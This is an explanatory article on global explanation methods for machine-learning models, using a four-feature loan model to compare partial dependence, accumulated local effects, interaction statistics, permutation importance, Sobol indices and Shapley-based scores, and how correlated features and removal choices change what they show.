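# Global explanations of machine-learning models: what they show about how a model decides, what they cost to compute, and whether its criteria can be judged fair or reasonable

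## What a global explanation describes and what it takes to make one

A global explanation describes how a trained machine-learning model decides across a whole population of cases. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use such models to score applicants, patients and claimants, but a model's rule may consist of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. Researchers have developed many ways to summarise the rule, such as curves, rankings, simpler stand-in models and short lists of the features that settle the outcome. People who ask for these summaries mostly want to learn on what grounds the model decides, and then whether those grounds are acceptable.

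A model here is a function f that turns an input into a score or a decision. The input consists of features, which are single variables such as income or postcode. The model's decision criteria are the features its output depends on and how the output depends on them. A global explanation describes those criteria over a population or a whole space of inputs. A local explanation accounts for the output for a single input, such as a bank's refusal of a particular applicant.

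### A small loan model

Consider a bank that records four yes/no facts about each applicant: high income (x1), low debt (x2), an address in a favoured postcode (x3) and ownership of a landline telephone (x4). Each is true of half the applicants, independently of the others. The model approves when income is high and at least one of low debt and favoured postcode holds:

f(x) = x1 AND (x2 OR x3)

| High income | Low debt | Favoured postcode | Share of applicants | Decision |
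|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | 4 in 8 | refuse |
| yes | yes | either | 2 in 8 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 1 in 8 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 1 in 8 | refuse |

So the model approves three applicants in eight and never uses the landline entry. Because the whole rule fits on one line, anyone can check an explanation method's result against it, which is rarely possible with a model in real use.

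For an applicant with low income, a complete local explanation is that income was low and no change to the other three entries would have reversed the refusal. That explanation is correct, but it does not show that postcode decides the outcome for every applicant with high income and high debt, who make up a quarter of all applicants. Local explanations for a thousand more low earners would not show this either.

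Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) define the difference between local and global explanations precisely in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A set of features is a local sufficient reason if fixing those features at one applicant's values determines the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is a global sufficient reason if the same holds for every possible applicant. Income alone is a local sufficient reason for the low earner's refusal, while the smallest global sufficient reason is income, debt and postcode together.

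Many global methods support only a weaker claim than that. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Global Model-Agnostic Methods* describes them as showing a model's average behaviour, often as expected values over the data. That average depends on which inputs are included. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) treats a global explanation as holding only for a region of inputs, for example those on which people intend to use the model. If the loan model is applied only to high earners, it approves three in four, and income explains none of the differences between its decisions.

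### Access to the model

An investigator with query access can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot see its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access and contrasts it with inspecting weights, activations or intermediate computations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the internals, and white-box access, which gives a full view.

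The distinction between black-box and grey-box access is not always clear. That paper classifies log-probabilities as grey-box access, but in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) the auditor used only queries and still received log-odds, from a function predict(X) that accepted any array of invented patients. Explanation methods commonly treat a score returned by a query as output. Unlike a bare yes or no, a score shows how close an applicant came to approval.

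Query access is enough to recover the loan model completely, in sixteen queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that this kind of access also works on any type of model and yields results faithful to how the system would behave in practice. However, those results cover only the inputs that were tested. With 60 yes/no features, testing every combination at a million queries a second would take more than 36,000 years, so the investigator has to sample and may miss a rule that applies only to a rare combination. Querying a large model can therefore only increase confidence that it ignores a feature, whereas anyone who can read the loan model's formula can see immediately that x4 is missing.

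Neither kind of access provides the population's true distribution. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, distinguish two common substitutes. One is a finite dataset, which can preserve the correlations among features. The other is the assumption that the features are independent, which is convenient but false for most data about people.

### The model, its accuracy and the world

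"Postcode is important" can mean that the model's output depends on postcode, that knowing the postcode makes predictions more accurate, or that moving house would change whether a person repays. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these meanings by defining when a feature is irrelevant under each. A feature is irrelevant to the model's computation if some function of the other features gives the same output as the model on every input. It is irrelevant to prediction if leaving it out does not raise the lowest achievable error. It is causally irrelevant if changing its value would not change the distribution of real outcomes.

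For the landline, the answers differ. The loan model ignores whether an applicant has one, but that information might still improve predictions of repayment if people with landlines tend to have lived at one address for years. Installing a landline would presumably not make anyone more creditworthy.

When features are redundant, the features a model uses can also differ from those needed to predict the outcome. Suppose all the high earners in a town own landlines and nobody else does. The model still uses income, but a bank without income data could predict repayment just as well from landline ownership. Interactions between features cause a different problem. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two independent coin flips and an outcome that is 1 exactly when the flips differ. Neither flip alone carries any information about the outcome, but together they determine it.

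The meanings coincide under certain conditions. Raskutti and colleagues prove, for example, that dependence in the function matches statistical dependence given the other features if the features determine the outcome without noise, the function is smooth enough and no feature is redundant. Association matches causation if the feature's values were assigned at random. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and loan data meet hardly any of them. Repayment is noisy, and incomes are not assigned at random.

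A global explanation of f is therefore a claim about f. As Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) write in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, a model "can be inherently explainable but wrong". In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish a person's true attribute from the value that someone enters into the algorithm. Typing "yes" in the income box changes the loan model's input and may change its decision, but it does not change the applicant's income. Explanations describe how the model uses the entered value, so conclusions about the applicant need evidence from outside the model.

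### Hiding a feature

Many methods measure what a feature does by hiding it and recording how the output changes. But a model with four inputs cannot run on three, so the method must replace the hidden value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), by Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, compares many ways to do this, the simplest of which is to use a fixed default value. Two of them matter most for what we can conclude from a global explanation.

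Marginal removal replaces the hidden value with random values drawn independently of the other features, and averages the model's output over these draws. The SHAP literature calls this "interventional". SHAP divides a single output among the features using Shapley values, which are each feature's average contribution over all orders of revealing the features. Conditional removal instead averages the output over the values that the hidden feature takes in cases that match on all the known features. When the features are independent, as in the loan model, both methods give the same numbers.

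Marginal and conditional removal give different results in the town where landlines and high incomes coincide. If everything about an applicant is hidden except whether she owns a landline, the expected approval rate under marginal removal is 3/8 either way, so the landline gets no credit. Under conditional removal, the rate is 3/4 with a landline and zero without one, because landline ownership reveals income. The landline then looks like a strong criterion, even though the model never reads it. This also happens when the correlation is imperfect. If landline and income agree for nine people in ten, the conditional rates are 67.5 and 7.5 percent.

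Janzing and colleagues give a minimal example of this kind, in which the model returns x1 and a second feature, x2, always equals x1. Conditional removal gives x2 half of the credit for the output, while marginal removal gives it none. They conclude that marginal removal is the right choice, because an algorithm's inputs are the causes of its output and a method should vary those causes one at a time.

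The drawback of marginal removal is that it gives the model inputs unlike any real case. To hide income in the town, the method must run the model on low earners with landlines, and there are none. This is harmless for a one-line rule, but a trained model has learned nothing about such inputs, and its output on them may be arbitrary. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the third is redrawn independently, almost every resulting input is impossible. The paper also cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a developer can exploit this with a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones.

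A second model might approve applicants who own a landline and have low debt or a favoured postcode. In the town, it would treat every resident exactly as the first model does. Conditional removal cannot distinguish the two models, because it averages only over residents. Marginal removal can, and it credits income in the first model and landlines in the second. The real disagreement is about whether that difference is worth knowing. It is useful if the bank may one day use the model in another town, or if someone asks which column the software reads, but it is irrelevant to describing how the town's residents fare.

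Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, therefore argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they ran an experiment to support each method. In one, they trained a model to predict default risk on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by each method, then set the top-ranked features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is weaker evidence for the marginal method than it seems, because in a linear model like theirs a feature's marginal score is the change in the prediction when that feature is set to its average. The marginal ranking's advantage therefore follows almost directly from how the score is defined.

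In their other experiment, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because a sparse model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional removal was less necessary with a model that spread weight over correlated genes.

The same paper gives an example relevant to fairness, a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the list of features to explain, conditional removal gave it credit, although the model did not take it as an input. That credit is wrong as a description of what the model uses, but it is useful to an investigator looking for proxies because it indicates that the permitted features carry information about an excluded one. However, conditional removal requires more computation.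 Kumar and colleagues point out that exact calculation needs a separate distribution for every subset of known features, which means over a billion distributions for 30 features. The credit each feature receives also depends on which features are on the list.

### How hard the computation is

Some global explanations take little computation, but others take too much to be feasible for large models. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem, which here means the size of the model and the number of features. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists call problems with such an algorithm tractable and call the class of these problems P. Trying every input takes more than polynomial time, because each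 extra yes/no feature doubles the number of inputs.

A yes/no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is "Does landline ownership ever change a decision?" Two applicants who differ only in landline ownership and receive different decisions prove a "yes", though finding them may take a long search. A question belongs to the class coNP if every "no" has such a proof. One example is "Do income, debt and postcode settle every decision?" Two applicants who agree on all three and receive different decisions prove a "no". A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Almost all specialists expect that P differs from NP, which would mean that no such algorithm exists.

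Answering a question on the second level of the hierarchy takes one search inside another. An example is "Is there a set of three features that settles this applicant's decision, whatever the values of the other features?" This requires a search for a suitable set, and checking each proposed set is itself a coNP question. Counting problems, which form the class #P, involve finding how many solutions there are, such as how many of the sixteen possible inputs the loan model approves (six). Counting can't stop at the first solution as a search can, and theorists believe that exact counting is harder than anything on the second level. This matters for explanations because computing an exact average over all inputs amounts to counting.

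Some hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them may grow very quickly with one quantity that stays small in practice, but grows only polynomially with everything else. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) gives such an algorithm for choosing the k features that most reliably determine a model's decisions. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features and in (ck/ε)^k, where c is the largest number of values any feature takes and ε is the permitted shortfall from the best choice. If every feature is yes/no, choosing three of them with a permitted shortfall of 0.1 makes that expression 60 cubed, or 216,000, whether the model has twenty features or two thousand.

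In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas, needs time exponential in the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, lists what depended on the hypothesis. Hardness results that assume it are no longer supported, though they may still be true. Results that assume only that P differs from NP are unaffected, because that question remains open.

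All these classifications describe the worst case. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem correctly for every model, but the problem may still be easy for a particular model. An algorithm with a better worst case can also be slower in practice. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat the clause-learning method used by today's practical solvers, even though that method takes exponential time in the worst case. A problem that is hard to solve exactly may also be easy to approximate. Counting a large neural network's approvals exactly may be infeasible, but 10,000 random queries estimate the share of approvals to within about one percentage point, regardless of the number of features.

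## Curves that show the average effect of a feature

To see how a model treats one value of a feature, an investigator can give that value to every case in a random sample and average the model's outputs. Repeating this with other values traces out a curve. Jerome Friedman proposed this method, called partial dependence, in 2001, and it is still widely used.

### Partial dependence

The computation starts from a table of n real cases and a grid of values for the feature of interest, j. The investigator writes the first grid value into column j of every row, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on all n altered rows and averages the outputs. The same steps for each further grid value give the rest of the curve. At a grid value v,

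PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ)

where rᵢ stands for the other features of row i. This amounts to marginal removal of every feature except j. On the loan model it gives these averages:

| Feature | Approval rate with "no" for everyone | Approval rate with "yes" for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0 | 0.75 |
| Low debt | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Favoured postcode | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Landline | 0.375 | 0.375 |

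Yes/no features need only two grid points, but a coarse grid can miss part of a numerical feature's effect. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *Woodelf++*, give the example of a fraud model that has learned to treat users as suspicious if they leave their salary at a default of 60,000. Even a thousand grid points might skip that value. Their solution works for ensembles of decision trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. Each tree consists of questions such as "Is the salary above 40,000?" The output can change only at a threshold in one of these questions, so a curve computed at all the thresholds is complete. For the transaction amount in a fraud dataset, 66 thresholds gave the exact curve, while 100 evenly spaced points missed some of its jumps. The investigator has to read the thresholds from the trees, so query access is not enough.

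### Correlated features and accumulated local effects

When features are correlated, partial dependence has the same drawback as marginal removal, because it averages over inputs that never occur. Molnar's textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* gives the example of a model that predicts a house's value from its living area and number of rooms. To compute the curve at 30 square metres, the method assigns that area to every house, including those with ten rooms.

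Conditional removal would average only over real houses of about 30 square metres, but living area would then get credit for the number of rooms, just as the landline got credit for income.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects, which average differences in output instead. The investigator divides the feature's range into narrow intervals, usually with equal numbers of rows in each. For every row in an interval, the model runs twice, with the feature at the interval's upper end and then at its lower end, and everything else unchanged. The average difference is the local effect in that interval. Adding up the local effects from the lowest interval to the one containing v gives the curve:

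ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − c

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to v, and the inner sum over the nₖ rows whose value of j lies in interval k, which extends from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. The constant c shifts the curve so that it averages zero over the data. For houses of about 30 square metres, the calculation might compare the model's outputs at 29 and 31 square metres, both plausible sizes for those houses. Each house's number of rooms is the same in both runs, so any amount it adds to the valuation regardless of size cancels out.

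Apley tested both curves on 200 cases in which two features, x1 and x2, were nearly equal and the outcome was x1 + x2². A decision tree with 100 leaves gave outputs that were much too high where x1 was small and x2 was large, a region with no data. Partial dependence averaged over that region and overstated the output at small x1, while the accumulated curve stayed close to x1's true effect, a straight line. Apley then trained neural networks on 50 new datasets of this kind, with some noise added, and many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

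Correlation between features distorts these curves more for some models than for others. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,250 cases with two features correlated at 0.9 and compared the estimated curves with the true ones. With a well-tuned tree ensemble, the mean squared error for one of these features was 0.28 for partial dependence and 0.016 for accumulated local effects. With a smooth additive model that included pairwise terms, the errors were 0.005 and 0.002. The additive model had the right form for these data, so it presumably extrapolated well to combinations of feature values missing from its training data.

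The narrower the intervals, the better accumulated local effects avoid impossible inputs. A yes/no feature has a single interval that covers everyone, so in the town where landlines and high incomes coincide, the method still has to run the loan model on low earners with landlines. Its results match those of partial dependence: a difference of 0.75 for income, 0.25 each for debt and postcode, and zero for the landline. Unordered categories such as occupations must first be put in some order, and the curve depends on the order the investigator chooses. Because the method stays close to the data, it also reveals little about how the model would behave in a town with a different population.

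### Effects that cancel out

Both curves are averages, so they can be flat even when every output depends on the feature. One example is f = x1 · x2, where x2 is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of x1. The output rises one for one with x1 in half the cases and falls at the same rate in the other half. The average output is zero at every value of x1, so both curves are flat. The landline's flat line in the loan model looks the same, and only the formula shows that the model does not use the landline.

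Apley considers the same product when both features are normally distributed around zero with correlation ρ. Partial dependence stays flat at zero, but the accumulated curve is proportional to ρ(x1² − 1), which is U-shaped when ρ is positive. The curve rises on the right because cases with high x1 tend to have positive x2, and falls on the left because cases with low x1 tend to have negative x2. For any single case, though, the output is a straight line in x1. Apley calls the choice between the two curves "largely academic", because neither means much without the interaction.

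The simplest remedy is to plot a separate curve for every row, as Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) do in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. They call these individual conditional expectation curves, and their average is the partial dependence curve. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose with a feature if another feature was positive and fell with it otherwise, then trained boosted trees on them. Judging by the partial dependence curve, the feature seemed hardly to matter, but the individual curves formed two groups, one rising and one falling.

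In the loan model, the individual curves for debt jump from refusal to approval for the quarter of applicants who have a high income and an unfavoured postcode, and are flat for everyone else. The average curve rises from 0.25 to 0.5, although no individual curve does.

With many rows the curves overlap, and differences in height can obscure differences in shape. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also plot centred curves, which all start at zero, and the curves' slopes, which coincide if and only if the feature does not interact with any other. In data on Boston-area house prices, the average curve for the age of the homes was almost flat, but the centred curves diverged by up to 14 percent of the price range. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in districts with larger homes and to fall in the others.

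### Main effects and interactions

Individual curves make an interaction visible, but someone still has to guess which features cause it. Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) separates the contributions by writing the model as a sum:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + terms for three or more features

The constant f₀ is the average output. The main effect fⱼ is the average output at a given value of feature j, minus f₀. The interaction fⱼₖ is the average output at given values of both features, minus f₀ and the two main effects. Terms for three or more features follow the same pattern. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* points out that a partial dependence curve is then the main effect plus f₀. If the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output. Variance-based importance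 scores rely on this.

For the loan model, f₀ is 3/8. Income contributes plus or minus 3/8, and debt and postcode plus or minus 1/8 each. The four interactions, one for each pair of features and one for all three, also contribute plus or minus 1/8 each. The main effects alone would give a high earner with high debt and an unfavoured postcode a score of 1/2, but the interactions subtract 1/2, so the model refuses such applicants. Over the population, the interactions account for 4/15 of the output's variance, none of which appears in the single-feature curves.

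The number of terms in a functional decomposition doubles with each added feature. Ten features give 1,024 terms, including 45 pairs and 120 triples, and few people can interpret anything beyond pairs. Molnar's chapter *Functional Decomposition* describes a generalised version for dependent features, but it requires solving a large system of equations for all terms at once and can mix the effects of correlated features. Apley notes that when x1 and x2 are correlated, no decomposition with uncorrelated main effects returns x1 and x2, even for f = x1 + x2. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects both return them.

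The H-statistic condenses each interaction into a number. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, compare the joint partial dependence of two features with the sum of their separate curves, all centred at zero:

H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ²

The sums run over the rows of the data. A value of 0 means the two features do not interact, and 1 normally means they affect the output only through their interaction. A companion statistic measures how much one feature interacts with all the others combined. Friedman and Popescu tried the method on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features. Three features affected the outcome jointly, two others interacted as a pair, and another three acted separately. The statistic identified the five interacting features and showed no sign of interaction for the three separate ones.

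H² is the interaction's share of the pair's joint effect, so it can be large when that effect is small. In the loan model, the interaction terms for income and debt and for debt and postcode are equally large, but H² is 1/11 for the first pair and 1/3 for the second, because income has a strong effect of its own that increases the first pair's denominator. Molnar's chapter *Feature Interaction* suggests also plotting the square root of the numerator, which would be equal for these two pairs. It also warns that H² can exceed 1, and that correlated features can inflate it because the joint curve averages over unlikely inputs.

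Friedman and Popescu judge whether a value is large by retraining the model on artificial data without interactions and computing the statistic again. An outside auditor usually cannot do this. They also try to discourage interactions that a model learns only because its features are correlated, since these may not exist in the world. But such interactions affect the model's outputs, so they are real to someone describing the model.

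### Curves for separate regions

Regional methods divide the cases into groups that one average curve summarises well. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) presents GADGET, which searches for splits that leave as little interaction as possible within each group. In the loan model, splitting the debt curve by income gives a flat line at zero for low earners and a rise from 0.5 to 1 for high earners. Splitting the high earners again by postcode gives a jump from 0 to 1 in unfavoured postcodes and a flat line at 1 in favoured ones, and these curves, with the one for low earners, describe the model's whole rule.

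Dividing the data into regions can also bring marginal and conditional averages closer together. In an example from *GRANITE* (2026), the two kinds of curve for temperature and humidity differed widely at low and high values, but aligned closely after the method divided the data by hour and temperature. A reader can be more confident in a curve when both ways of averaging produce it.

The labels of the regions need more caution. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) warns that an interaction with one feature also appears with that feature's correlated proxies, so an algorithm may split the data on the feature or on a proxy. In the town, dividing residents by landline gives the same groups as dividing them by income. The report could read "for residents with a landline, low debt raises approval", which is true of every resident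 but names a feature that the model never uses.

### Queries and sampling error

A partial dependence curve takes one model query per row of data for each grid point. Accumulated local effects take two queries per row, regardless of the number of intervals. The H-statistic takes far more queries because it needs the joint curve's value at every row, and each value is an average over all rows. *Feature Interaction* gives a worst case of 2n² queries per pair of features for n rows.

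With 500 features, 1,000 rows and 50 grid points, computing partial dependence for every feature takes 25 million queries, while accumulated local effects take one million. There are 124,750 pairs of features, so computing every H-statistic could take about 250 billion queries, or nearly three days at a million queries a second. With 10,000 rows it would take more than nine months. Using a sample of the rows saves time but makes the statistic unstable. Computing the one-against-all statistic first, as Friedman and Popescu do, takes fewer queries because pairs are then examined only for the features that interact with something.

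For tree ensembles, partial dependence takes much less computation if the investigator can read the trees. The algorithm in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) processes the data rows and the grid points separately, so its running time grows with the sum of their numbers instead of the product. Wettenstein and colleagues also treated each path through a tree separately. On a fraud dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 features, the standard software scikit-learn took 58.5 minutes to compute partial dependence at five points per feature, and their program took under 15 seconds. It also computed the interactions among all subsets of features, for every row, in less than five minutes. These interactions include the differences that the H-statistic squares. Computing those for the pairs alone by querying the model, at 2n² queries per pair and a million queries a second,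 would take more than a thousand years.

Both kinds of curve are estimated from a sample of rows. Heiß and colleagues separate the error that comes from the model, which may have learned the wrong relationship, from the error that comes from the rows used to draw the curve. With n rows, the variance due to the rows is proportional to 1/n for partial dependence and to about K/n for accumulated local effects with K intervals. Using more, narrower intervals therefore requires no extra queries but makes the curve less precise.

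This matters when analysts compute curves on held-out data to guard against overfitting. In one simulation with an overfitted tree ensemble, the variance of an accumulated curve was 1.02 on the 1,250 training rows and 4.66 on a validation set of 250 rows, which left only two or three rows per interval. The corresponding variances for partial dependence were 0.09 and 0.11. Heiß and colleagues found negligible bias from using training data across their simulations, and they often prefer training data because there is more of it.

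Cross-validation, which averages curves from five models trained on different parts of the data, reduced the variance further, to 0.66 for the accumulated curve. This helps an analyst learn about the underlying relationship, but it is less suitable for auditing a particular bank's model, because none of the five is the model that decides on applicants.

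## Scores that rank the features

A model with 500 features has 500 effect curves, more than most people will look at. Analysts therefore often reduce each feature to one number and rank the features by it. Common scores are permutation importance, Sobol indices, SAGE and mean absolute SHAP. They can rank the same features differently, because permutation importance and SAGE measure how much a feature contributes to the model's accuracy, while Sobol indices and mean absolute SHAP measure how much it changes the model's output.

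### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. The analyst measures the model's error on cases with known outcomes, shuffles one column so that each case gets another case's value, and measures the error again. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio, which they call model reliance:

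MRⱼ = E[L(y, f(x′ⱼ, r))] / E[L(y, f(xⱼ, r))]

Here L is the loss (a penalty for wrong outputs), y is the outcome, r stands for the other features, and x′ⱼ is the value of feature j from another case chosen at random. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling leaves the error unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the error. Other researchers use the difference between the two errors instead.

In the loan model, shuffling the income column gives half of the applicants a different income entry. Income matters only for the three in four applicants who have low debt or a favoured postcode, so the decision changes for 37.5 percent of all applicants. Debt matters only for high earners with an unfavoured postcode, who are a quarter of all applicants, so shuffling it changes 12.5 percent of decisions. Shuffling postcode also changes 12.5 percent, and shuffling the landline column changes none.

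The more accurate the model, the more these changes raise its error. Suppose it is wrong about one applicant in ten, at random. Shuffling income then raises the error from 10 to 40 percent, a ratio of 4, and shuffling debt or postcode raises it to 20 percent, a ratio of 2. But if the model were right only half the time, the error would stay at 50 percent whichever column the analyst shuffled. Income would score no higher than the landline, although it would affect as many decisions as before. To learn on what grounds the bank refuses people, an analyst should therefore compare the decisions made after shuffling with the original decisions, rather than with whether applicants repaid.

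Some analysts instead delete the feature's column and train a new model. Fisher and colleagues point out that this compares two models and does not measure how much either relies on the feature. In the town where landlines and high incomes coincide, a model trained without income could use landlines, so income would seem unimportant even if the bank's model relied on it heavily.

### Sobol indices

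Sobol indices need no outcomes. They build on the main effects and interactions of functional ANOVA. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, describe two versions, which analysts usually divide by the total variance:

Sⱼ = Var(E[f(x) | xⱼ]) / Var(f(x))

Tⱼ = E[Var(f(x) | r)] / Var(f(x))

The first-order index S is the share of the variance due to the feature's main effect. The total index T also includes every interaction involving the feature. In the loan model, income has a first-order index of 60 percent and a total index of 80 percent. Debt and postcode each have a first-order index of 6.7 percent and a total index of 26.7 percent. The first-order indices add up to 73 percent because they leave out the interactions, and the total indices add up to 133 percent because they include each interaction once for every feature involved.

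When features are correlated, the variance no longer splits into a separate contribution from each. Owen and Prieur note that one generalisation of the method can give a negative score to a feature that the model uses, ranking it below a feature that the model ignores, which scores zero. They recommend the Shapley value instead.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide what a team earns among its members. To apply it to one applicant, the analyst reveals her features one at a time and records how the expected output changes with each. Take an applicant with a high income, low debt and a favoured postcode. Before anything is known about her, the expected output is the general approval rate, 3/8. Once everything is known it is 1. How much of the rise falls to each feature depends on the order:

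| Order of revealing | Income adds | Debt adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, postcode | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| income, postcode, debt | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| debt, income, postcode | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| debt, postcode, income | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| postcode, income, debt | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| postcode, debt, income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The landline adds nothing at any point, so leaving it out does not change the averages. These averages are the applicant's SHAP values, and they sum to 0.625, the difference between the model's output for her and the general approval rate.

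For d features and any function v that gives the worth of a set of known features, the same average is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that do not contain j, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, known as axioms:

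- Efficiency: the scores add up to the worth of all the features together, minus the worth of none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two functions, each score is the sum of the scores for those functions.

The proof applies once v is fixed. It gives no help in choosing v, and different choices lead to different global scores.

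For SHAP, v(S) is the expected output for one case when only the features in S are known. To get a global score, analysts average the absolute values over n cases, as in this formula from *φ-Table* (2025):

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

A second choice is v(S) = Var(E[f(x) | x_S]), the variance that the features in S explain. The resulting scores, called Shapley effects, divide the variance of the output among the features. If the features are independent, these scores split the variance from each interaction equally among the features involved, as Owen and Prieur explain, so each feature's score lies between its two Sobol indices.

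SAGE uses the model's accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define v(S) as the reduction in loss when the model knows the features in S, compared with always giving its average output:

v(S) = E[L(f_∅, y)] − E[L(f_S(x_S), y)]

Here f_S is the model's expected output given only the values of the features in S. If the analyst uses squared error as the loss and treats the model's own outputs as the outcomes, the SAGE values equal the Shapley effects.

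| Score on the loan model | Income | Debt | Postcode | Landline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by shuffling | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| First-order Sobol index | 60% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 80% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 0 |
| Shapley share of the variance | 68.9% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

All of these scores put the features in the same order, but income counts for three times as much as debt by one score and nine times as much by another. Mean absolute SHAP matches the shuffling figures here only because the features are independent, each is true of half the applicants, and a "yes" never counts against anyone. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (Zhou, Chen and Hu, 2022) criticises the averaging of SHAP values as ad hoc and sensitive to how the analyst does it. In the loan model, for example,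 income scores three times as much as debt if the analyst averages the absolute SHAP values, but six times as much if the analyst averages their squares.

SAGE, like permutation importance, can give low scores to features that strongly affect the output. If repayment were random and unrelated to anything in the application, the loan model would have a smaller squared error if it always gave its average output. Income would then have the lowest SAGE score, a negative one, because it moves the output away from that average more than any other feature does. This behavior makes the scores useful for finding faults. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a bank's marketing data, the month's SAGE score fell sharply, which pointed to the corrupted column.

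They also tested whether the scores predict how well a model performs with only some of the features. On five datasets, they trained models on thousands of random subsets of features and compared each model's loss with the total score of its features. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets, but the correlation for permutation importance was within about 0.003 of SAGE's on all five, so the more elaborate score added very little for this purpose.

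### Features that the model never reads

The choice between marginal and conditional removal affects all the Shapley-based scores. Suppose the bank's table also contains a group label that the model never reads, and that the label agrees with the favoured postcode for nine applicants in ten. The model and its decisions stay the same, but the scores now depend on how the method hides a feature:

| Score | Income | Debt | Postcode | Group label |
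|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by shuffling the whole column | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Decisions changed by shuffling among matching applicants | 37.5% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 0 |
| Shapley share of the variance, marginal removal | 68.9% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 0 |
| Shapley share of the variance, conditional removal | 70.0% | 16.6% | 9.5% | 3.9% |

Marginal removal gives the group label a score of zero, although the model approves 47.5 percent of one group and 27.5 percent of the other. Covert and colleagues make the same point about race and zip code. Conditional removal gives the label a score of 3.9 percent, because knowing someone's group helps to predict the decision. It also lowers postcode's score by more than a third, although the bank has changed only the list of features.

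The second row is a conditional version of permutation importance, which Fisher and colleagues propose for correlated features. The analyst shuffles postcode only among applicants who agree on everything else, including the group label. This avoids impossible inputs and measures how much the model relies on information that only postcode provides. Unlike conditional Shapley values, the score is always zero for a feature that the model does not use. However, two features that duplicate each other also both score zero, whereas conditional Shapley values give them equal scores. Applicants who match on everything else may also be rare. For numerical features, Fisher and colleagues instead predict the feature from the others and shuffle the prediction errors, which must be independent of the other features.

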